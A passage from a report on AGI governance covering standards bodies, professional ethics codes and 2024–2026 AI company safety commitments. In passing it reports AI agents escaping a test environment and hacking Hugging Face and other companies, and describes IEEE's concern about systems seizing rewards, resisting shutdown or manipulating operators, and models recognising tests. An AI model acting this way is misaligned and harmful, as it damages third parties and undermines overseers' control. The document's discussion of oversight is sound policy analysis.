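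The delay also shows that companies can have an incentive to slow the standards work. Some companies that help write the standards would rather not face the new duties, and lawmakers postponed the duties because progress on the standards was slow. This incentive matters even if nobody stalled deliberately. The Commission had first proposed starting the duties when the standards were ready, or by a final cut-off date at the latest, which would have strengthened the incentive. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties should now begin even if the standards are late again.

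None of this concerns AGI directly. The high-risk rules depend mainly on what people use a system for. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. For those models, a code of practice serves the purpose that harmonised standards may serve later.

### The speed problem

At the recent pace of AI progress, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would double several times during a three-year standards project. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates are shorter. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put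 the doubling time at roughly four months. So did the UK AI Security Institute in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(36/*d*) in 36 months. That is 512-fold growth if the doubling time is four months and about 35-fold if it is seven. On the nine-month route, the quantity would grow about fivefold with the four-month doubling time and 2.4-fold with the seven-month one.

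These figures illustrate a mismatch and are not a forecast. The trend could slow or accelerate, and a three-month difference in the doubling time changes the result almost fifteenfold. A model that can complete tasks 512 times as long is also not 512 times as dangerous, nor does it make a standard 512 times as outdated.

How much the slow pace of standards work matters depends on what the standard contains. A rule that a named manager must approve each release could survive several generations of models, but a fixed set of test questions might become too easy before the committee finished voting on it. ITU's 2025 report on AI governance describes technical progress in months and policy progress in years, and mentions Yoshua Bengio's view that AGI could be a few years away. If he is right, a committee that began work on an AGI standard only when the first such system appeared would finish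 it about three years late.

### What an AGI standard could specify

Committees could start with processes, because auditors already know how to check them. A standard could require a developer to decide before training which abilities would make it stop, who has the authority to halt a release, and how it will protect the model from theft. Similar work has begun in the United States. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited contributions to a standard on the risks of the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, supports the work. ANSI (2026) called the framework "newly approved" the same month, but the drafters were still looking for contributors, so this probably refers to the project rather than a finished text.

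Test methods are the next most promising subject. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The aim is to make results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and countries, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the interface, which shows why this would help. A standard could require testers to report the interface, the number of attempts and the computing power they allowed, but let them replace the questions as models improve.

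A common format for incident reports should also be feasible. It could define a serious incident and list what a developer must record, such as the model involved, the permissions it had, what it did and how people noticed. SC 42 is already developing a standard on how AI systems log events, and those logs would supply some of the evidence. At the Bridgetown summit, there was a proposal for countries to report serious incidents to one another, which would be much easier if they all recorded the same facts. A law or treaty would still be needed to make reporting mandatory.

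Thresholds are harder to standardize. A standard can explain how to count the operations used in training, which is the measure in California's law, but that count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but it would need a test that experts accept. It would also require a political decision about how much risk is tolerable, and a two-thirds vote of national standards bodies is a weak basis for making that decision for everyone.

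There is no accepted test for several of the most important properties, including whether a system is AGI, whether its aims match its developer's, and whether people could keep control of a system more capable than they are. The UN's scientific panel warned that tests of behaviour are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A standards committee could reasonably require developers to disclose which tests they ran and how uncertain the results are, but any pass mark it set for alignment today would be a guess.

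### Who sits on the committees

The people who write these standards have considerable influence over what "safe" and "capable" will mean in practice. According to ISO, experts in the working groups act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates. But somebody has to pay for their time over several years, which favours large companies, governments and well-funded institutes.

The United States had a leading role in SC 42 from the start. The subcommittee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was American, and ANSI supplied the committee manager, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026). The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018 and voted there to include societal concerns in its work. When it met in Singapore in April 2026, more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts took part.

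China has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI and leads 78 international AI standards, according to official figures in Legal Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026). *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) divides the 78 into 29 standards on basic subjects, such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular industries, including smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water supply.

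The total includes projects at an early stage, so it is less impressive than it sounds. For instance, a standard on AI for running smart cities has only been accepted as a project, although 16 countries have sent experts. Few of the industry standards are likely to affect frontier models. China has one vote, like every other member, however many experts it sends. But experts write the drafts that everyone else comments on, so a country with hundreds of experts can contribute to far more drafts than a country with five.

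China is also prominent at ITU. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads ITU's work on evaluating models, and that the new group on AI in robots has Chinese leaders. Arnaud Taddei of the chip and software company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised their participation. If he is right, China's influence is partly a result of other countries' neglect of ITU.

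Frontier developers take part mainly through national committees and industry associations. In July 2026, the head of the Frontier Model Forum moderated a public ANSI discussion of the US framework for frontier AI, with panelists from Microsoft, a government standards institute and the University of California, Berkeley. An Anthropic lawyer chaired a second discussion, on AI agents. The committees need the developers' knowledge of their models, but the developers also have an interest in standards that describe what they already do.

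Civil society groups have a harder time taking part. An international non-profit can apply to become a liaison organisation, which can comment on drafts and, in the highest category, propose new standards, but cannot vote. Its application needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. To join at committee level, it must also have members around the world or across a broad region, which excludes many small groups. A group without liaison status has to persuade its national body, which may hear more often from industry.

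In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the AI Act's standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request is particularly important because harmonised standards are voluntary only in name. Most companies will probably follow them so that they are presumed to comply with the Act, and the technical choices of CEN and CENELEC committees will therefore affect job and loan applicants who have never heard of either body.

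## IEEE, ACM and IFIP as professional societies

IEEE, ACM and IFIP address engineers and researchers directly through their codes of ethics, and all three have worked on AI. IEEE gave AGI the most attention, publishing detailed draft recommendations in 2016 and 2017, but it left them out of the final document. ACM's code and recent policy papers concern computing or AI in general. IFIP put AGI on the programme of a session at a UN forum in 2025.

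### IEEE's draft advice on AGI

IEEE's standards arm set up its Global Initiative on AI ethics in April 2016, under the supervision of its standards board, according to IEEE (2018). More than 100 experts wrote the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The initiative released it for public comment that December and received over 200 pages of feedback.

One of the eight committees behind IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) wrote its chapter on AGI and artificial superintelligence. The committee compared the possible effects of such systems to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and warned that a good outcome was not guaranteed. It expected unintended behaviour to become more dangerous as systems gained autonomy and worked across more subjects, so developers would have to put increasing effort into safety. Because the committee set no threshold at which a system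 becomes AGI, it avoided much of the dispute over definitions.

The committee's main technical concern was that developers might specify a system's goal badly. For example, a system rewarded for completing tasks might try to take control of the reward, or it might gather resources and resist being switched off because both would help it reach its goal. The committee wanted developers to build systems whose reasoning people can follow and which people can shut down and modify without the system resisting.

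The committee also thought that adding safety later might be very difficult, and gave the programming language C as an example. To save memory, C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice left programs open to buffer overflows, which were still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities when the committee wrote. The committee concluded that developers of highly capable AI should choose methods from the start that produce systems they can align.

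The committee called this making a system "safe by design". A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not qualify, even if restrictions prevent it from doing so. Monitors, isolated test environments and similar restrictions should be a backup. Almost ten years later, the UN's scientific panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were still lacking.

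The committee recommended that organisations set up review boards of impartial experts to follow a project from its beginning. Certain events would trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or resisting correction. Researchers who thought their laboratory was ignoring good safety practice should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution. The committee wanted laboratories to share safety research openly, but was less sure about sharing other results, which might help people build dangerous systems.

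The plan has a weakness because the developer would create the board. The committee noted that Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had boards, but it did not propose giving a board the power to stop a project. It also advised researchers to choose designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team", which suggests that it did not want to rely on researchers' good intentions.

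The second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, from December 2017, kept the AGI chapter, as an outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017) shows, but the First Edition, published in 2019, did not. According to the First Edition's acknowledgements, the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality, each by a different committee, were missing "for timing reasons". IEEE could still publish them after reviewing and accepting them, so the omission is not evidence that it rejected the advice. It did leave the most widely circulated version without a chapter on AGI. Even the chapters that did appear carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy.

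### IEEE 7000 and a worked example

IEEE numbered the initiative's standards projects from P7000 upwards and let anyone join the working groups. The first nine cover ethical design, transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias, children's data, employers' data, personal AI agents, robotics and systems that nudge people's behaviour. None has AGI in its title. A tenth, P7009, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems and overlaps with the AGI committee's advice that systems should fail gracefully.

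IEEE 7000, the first of the series, gives organisations a process for taking ethical values into account while they design a system. According to Technology and Society, the working group had a draft by 2018 and tested it in case studies. It then spent two years revising the draft and answered over a thousand comments from three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021. ISO and IEC adopted the text as an international standard in November 2022 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022*, 2022).

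The standard has four main processes. Suppose a housing association wants an AI agent that reads tenants' repair requests, decides how urgent they are and books contractors.

The team first describes how the agent will work and in what setting. It lists who will use the agent and who else the agent will affect, including tenants, contractors and neighbours. It also decides what the agent may do without asking anyone. At this stage the team might notice that some elderly tenants report repairs only by telephone.

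It then asks these people which values are at stake and ranks the answers. Tenants might worry about their safety if the agent overlooks a gas leak, about the privacy of photographs taken inside their homes, and about fairness if people who write well get faster repairs. Contractors might worry about losing work because of an unexplained rating. These values can conflict. For instance, longer message histories might help the agent judge urgency but would mean storing more personal information. The team and its managers have to settle such conflicts and record their reasons.

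In the third process, the team turns each value into requirements that can be checked. For safety, any message that might describe a gas leak must reach a staff member within two minutes. For fairness, the average waiting time for the same fault must not depend on the language of the request.

Finally, the team looks for ways the design could break these requirements and chooses measures to prevent it. The agent might not recognise a Polish description of gas, so the team tests it with messages in every language the tenants use and sends doubtful cases to staff. Throughout all four processes, the team tells the people affected about its decisions. If a tenant later complains about a delay, an investigator should be able to trace the agent's behaviour back to a requirement, and the requirement to a value. arc42's *IEEE 7000-2021*, a summary for software engineers, lists this traceability among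 the standard's main purposes.

A team following the process would probably produce a better repairs service than one thinking only about cost. But the team, not the standard, set the two-minute limit, and another team could choose an hour. IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy (GlobalSpec catalogue entry, 2021). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it helps an organisation manage its decisions but does not specify what they should be.

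The process is also harder to apply to a frontier model. The housing association can name its tenants and describe what the agent is for. A company training a general-purpose model does not know most of the ways it will be used, and almost anyone could be affected. The company could apply IEEE 7000 to each product it builds on the model, but by then it would already have decided to train the model.

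### ACM's code and policy papers

ACM revised its code of ethics in 2018, for the first time since 1992. Under the code, computing professionals should contribute to human well-being, avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy, among other duties. They should also take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. The code calls for developers to reassess a system's risks frequently if nobody can reliably predict them, or not to deploy it.

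The code does not mention AGI, but that last duty applies to any model whose abilities surprise its developers. Its main limitation is that it concerns deployment, but some of the risks the IEEE committee described could arise while a company is still using a model internally.

Members also have a duty to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. Under the code, they may have to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing, though careless reporting can itself cause harm.

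ACM's policy papers are advice to governments and companies, and do not bind members. In 2023, its Technology Policy Council issued principles on generative AI, recommending legal limits on deployment where necessary to minimise harm, and human oversight of high-risk systems. The principles also cover ownership of creative work, control over personal data and ways for people to get a system's errors corrected. In 2026, ACM published a short paper for policymakers, called a TechBrief, on agentic AI systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agentic AI is closer to AGI than generative AI is, since OpenAI's definition of AGI includes autonomy, but a highly autonomous agent can still be limited to one kind of work.

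### IFIP, its certification arm and the 2025 forum

IFIP later adopted ACM's 2018 code, according to ITU's *Importance of Professional standards for AI development and testing* (2025), so the two bodies formally set the same standards for professionals. But IFIP's members are societies, so its code binds an individual engineer only if a national society adopts it and the engineer belongs to that society.

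IFIP's International Professional Practice Partnership (IP3) aims to make membership of a professional society more valuable by accrediting national societies' schemes for certifying computing professionals. It hopes that employers in different countries will recognise the same level of skill and ethical commitment. One of its directors is also a liaison to the ISO/IEC group on the skills of software and systems engineers. Certification does not, however, give an engineer any authority over an AI model.

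IP3's chair, Moira De Roche of South Africa, moderated an IFIP session at the World Summit on the Information Society Forum in Geneva on 11 July 2025. According to the programme, participants would "review the possibilities" of generative AI, agentic AI, AGI and superintelligence, and ask how professionals can make sure that people follow standards and codes when working with AI. The session lasted 45 minutes, and all six participants held positions in IFIP or IP3. The programme linked the session to education, decent work and reducing inequality. Naming AGI at a UN forum shows that IFIP considers it relevant to the profession, but the programme did not propose any rules for it.

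The three societies do not appear to have issued a joint position on AGI, but they have worked together on ethics before. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society both approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. Don Gotterbarn chaired the committee that wrote it, led the group that drafted ACM's 2018 code and now chairs IFIP's work on ethical frameworks. The societies therefore have the contacts to write a joint text on AGI.

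Their publications also cover the subject without taking a position. For instance, *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, reports on a September 2025 meeting where the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that developers should not build certain systems at all. The article is by a freelance writer and is not a statement by ACM.

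### Whether codes change decisions

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it is. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine they had just become lead developer at a fictional company.

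The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. They told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The scenarios came mostly from real dilemmas that developers had posted online and from an earlier study of business ethics. They covered subjects such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and reporting wrongdoing.

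The ACM code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any scenario. Excluding the two students who neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page did not change this result. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do", but that the profession needed to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

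In some scenarios, the code of ethics had little room to improve participants' answers. When asked whether they would take confidential code home to keep working on it, 59 of the 63 students said they would stay at the office instead. The code of ethics had plenty of room to help in another scenario, based on Volkswagen's diesel cars, in which participants decided whether to write software that would cheat a test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written it, including 43 per cent of those who saw the code of ethics and 38 per cent of those who did not.

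The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference of ten percentage points would usually not have been statistically significant. In the scenario on reporting, 71 per cent of professionals who saw the code chose one of the answers, compared with 59 per cent of the others, and the researchers could not distinguish that gap from chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the ACM code adds to a general statement of that kind. It measured what people said they would do after a few minutes' reading, so it cannot show whether years of teaching and discussion would have more influence.

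An unplanned result was more encouraging. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the diesel scenario, and none of them would have written the cheating software. The researchers suggested that connecting a decision with a well-known case might work better than a code of ethics. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may also differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not check the effect among working developers.

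Nobody appears to have directly repeated McNamara's experiment, which was adapted from a 1998 study of business students that also found no significant effect. Several studies in other fields have found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, so the evidence on codes in general is mixed. Research on AI developers supports McNamara's finding, but less directly. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a study by Vakkuri and colleagues in which some developers expressed ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in their products.

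This may be partly because many codes are vague. According to *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), they often give practitioners little they can act on, and companies can use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found a similar problem with IEEE's principles, which came with few tools for applying them. IEEE 7000, published two years later, provides a method, but no comparable experiment has shown whether teams that follow it make better decisions.

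### Why computing societies have less hold than medical or legal ones

In most countries, doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise. A regulator can bar a doctor from treating patients for seriously breaking the profession's rules. The licensing body is often separate from the medical association, but its control over entry to the profession makes the rules enforceable.

Software developers rarely need a licence. In the United States, the national council that writes licensing exams for engineers withdrew its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people had taken it. An AI researcher whom ACM expels can keep training models, and the employer need not know about the expulsion. Membership is voluntary, and many developers have little to do with IEEE or ACM. Only 51 of the 105 professionals in McNamara's experiment were familiar with ACM, and 39 knew that it had a code of ethics.

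Employers have much more influence over engineers than professional societies do. They decide what an engineer works on, set the pay and can dismiss someone who refuses. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections to the cheating software with managers, not with the authorities. A frontier developer's staff would face a similar choice if they thought a model was unsafe. Confidentiality agreements and valuable shares in the company could make it even harder to speak out. A society might also be reluctant to discipline these staff because many of its members work at the same companies, and it would have little access to the evidence.

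Licensing AI developers would strengthen the societies, but it would give them less control than medical regulators have. A surgeon personally decides how to operate, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model without any one of them being responsible for its behaviour, so it would be difficult to decide whose licence to withdraw. A company could also move the work to a country that required no licence. Licensing would be most useful for a few named roles, such as the person who approves a model's release, because a regulator could then hold that person responsible.

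### Codes in law, contracts and training

The societies reply that a code can be useful without changing an individual's decision, because it can inform laws, contracts and teaching. IEEE reports that policymakers around the world increasingly draw on the Global Initiative's work, and it has since launched a second phase of the initiative, partly because of generative AI. The claim about policymakers is IEEE's own assessment, and it would be more convincing with a list of laws and the wording they took from the initiative. Still, a legislature with little technical expertise has good reason to start from a text that hundreds of specialists have discussed.

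Contracts are a more definite way to enforce standards and codes. A hospital buying a diagnostic system could require the supplier to follow IEEE 7000 and hand over the record of its decisions. IEEE-USA, the society's US policy arm, argues that following standards when developing and using AI can help reduce risks. A buyer can enforce a code through a contract only if the code is specific. The buyer could check whether a supplier had kept a record of its ethical requirements, but a clause requiring the supplier to "avoid harm" would mostly lead to arguments about what counts as harm.

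Codes probably have the most influence through training, where teachers can spend weeks on them. The University of New Mexico has asked computing students to read ACM's code and prepare to discuss it in class, with McNamara's experiment as optional reading. Discussing the code alongside cases such as Volkswagen would fit the experiment's one encouraging result.

A code can also help someone who already wants to refuse. An engineer who cites a professional duty has a stronger position than one who cites personal discomfort, especially if colleagues cite the same duty. Frontier developers depend on specialists who are hard to replace, so these specialists could delay a project if many of them refused at once, but they would have to agree on when to refuse. ACM's call for "extraordinary care" leaves each engineer to decide what it means, whereas IEEE's 2016 draft named specific warning signs,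 including rapid self-improvement and resistance to correction. Those signs would be a better starting point for a professional duty on AGI, although the IEEE committee proposed them only as reasons for a review.

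## Commitments by AI company leaders

AI company executives can stop a training run or a release without anyone else's agreement. Since 2024, several have signed joint promises about how they will use that power. The main texts are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 and the Paris Call for AI safety and security of November 2026. All three are voluntary and apply mainly to "frontier" models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. None includes a commitment that takes effect when a company builds AGI.

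### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

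Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company must assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It must describe the safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

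Suppose a company decides that a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would test for this ability during training, add safeguards if the model came close, and then try to defeat them. If it kept succeeding and could not fix the safeguards, it would have to stop.

This promise is stronger than any that company leaders signed together in 2026. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It only has to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in that assessment. It can withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, although it should share more with its home government. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

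### Whether companies kept their promises

Voluntary promises were already in doubt when the companies signed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

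In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies. The count does not show whether the companies follow them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight earlier commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. The researchers used a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. The average on that measure was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

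A company that scored zero might still have protected its weights well without saying so. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. The researchers recommended that companies disclose verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) addresses AGI more directly. In its summer edition, independent reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. None of the seven scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential risk, although several say they are trying to build AGI. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement and on the institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Like the other two studies, the index predates the incidents of 2026, so it cannot show how the companies behave now.

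### Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most developers by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

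A serious argument for the change is that if the most cautious developer stops alone, a less cautious one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition removes the protection when it is most needed, because companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when a competitor is close behind.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which bar a company from developing a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, with no exception for a close race. But signatories may publicly revise their approach, so it would be difficult to show that Anthropic broke the commitments, and a company can weaken its most important promise while remaining a signatory in good standing.

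### Amodei's essay and the replies

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down together. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies during testing. On 8 September, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

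Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which endorsed the proposal but did not commit xAI to it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

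According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, the evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether a company follows its safety practices and report misbehaviour by its models. This could be a large improvement on testing a finished model, because an outsider who receives a model shortly before release may not learn what happened during training or how the company uses the model internally. An evaluator inside the company might, but access alone would not give them the power to stop a training run.

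Political leaders soon asked for more. On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders endorsed. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed agreed thresholds, which they did not specify. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

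### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. France had convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024.

Amodei told the members that poorly managed AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole". He wanted governments to ban using AI to make biological weapons and to agree on how to test models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also asked for better ways to verify the results and for countries to report serious incidents internationally. Altman was less specific, saying that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them.

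Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A standard that made every model refuse requests related to hacking could leave defenders worse off. Testers would have to measure how much a model helps defenders as well as attackers.

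The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory scheme and wanted the UN to concentrate on sharing best practices. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Barrot wanted an international framework. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

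The Council can impose duties on every UN member, but its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto a resolution. After Kratsios's speech, a binding resolution on testing looked very unlikely, and the meeting gave companies no new duties.

Executives risk little by asking for rules that their own government has just rejected. Large developers can also afford audits more easily than small ones, so regulation might help them against new competitors. Neither point makes the proposals wrong, but the executives' commitment should be judged by whether they accept similar duties where no government is stopping them.

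### The White House accord

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to settle how it would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the resulting rules were secret.

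On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

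If the auditor finds that the company's monitoring missed an agent that broke into a supplier's server, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which must have the monitoring repaired. The accord does not require the company to tell the supplier, publish the finding or delay the next model. Some states have laws on reporting critical incidents, so the company might have to notify the authorities anyway, but the accord adds nothing to that duty.

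The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The signatories will meet regularly to establish standards, which could reduce this problem. But the accord does not include the thresholds in the Seoul commitments or the international incident reporting that Amodei had requested at the UN.

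Despite its title, the accord is not about superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than people. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to draft a legal definition within 60 days. If that definition covers all AI, American officials will have no separate term for the systems that worry many AGI researchers most.

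Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accept only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to act against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor.

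Other laws may eventually give these promises more weight. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes new California laws on validating AI auditors and an Illinois requirement for safety audits. In October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and internal risk management. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. The accord was still voluntary in December 2026, with the force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI not due until around the beginning of February 2027.

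### The Paris Call

The next joint text came from France. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and civil society representatives, most of them by video, to continue talks from the G7 summit in Évian in June.

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call. Four civil society organisations and ten companies joined them, according to the list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with smaller firms such as Synthesia, which makes AI video.

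The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their governments were not among the first signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The EU has its own rules for these models, but no official EU representative appeared on the list of participants, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report from the news agency dpa-AFX.

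The developers of advanced models agreed to publish what they know about their systems' abilities, limitations and risks. They will also create ways to interrupt the systems, strengthen internal oversight and let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes these duties in the most detail.

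Both groups also promised a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on an existing international network for measuring advanced AI. The evaluations will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public database. They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether they need a new mechanism for international cooperation.

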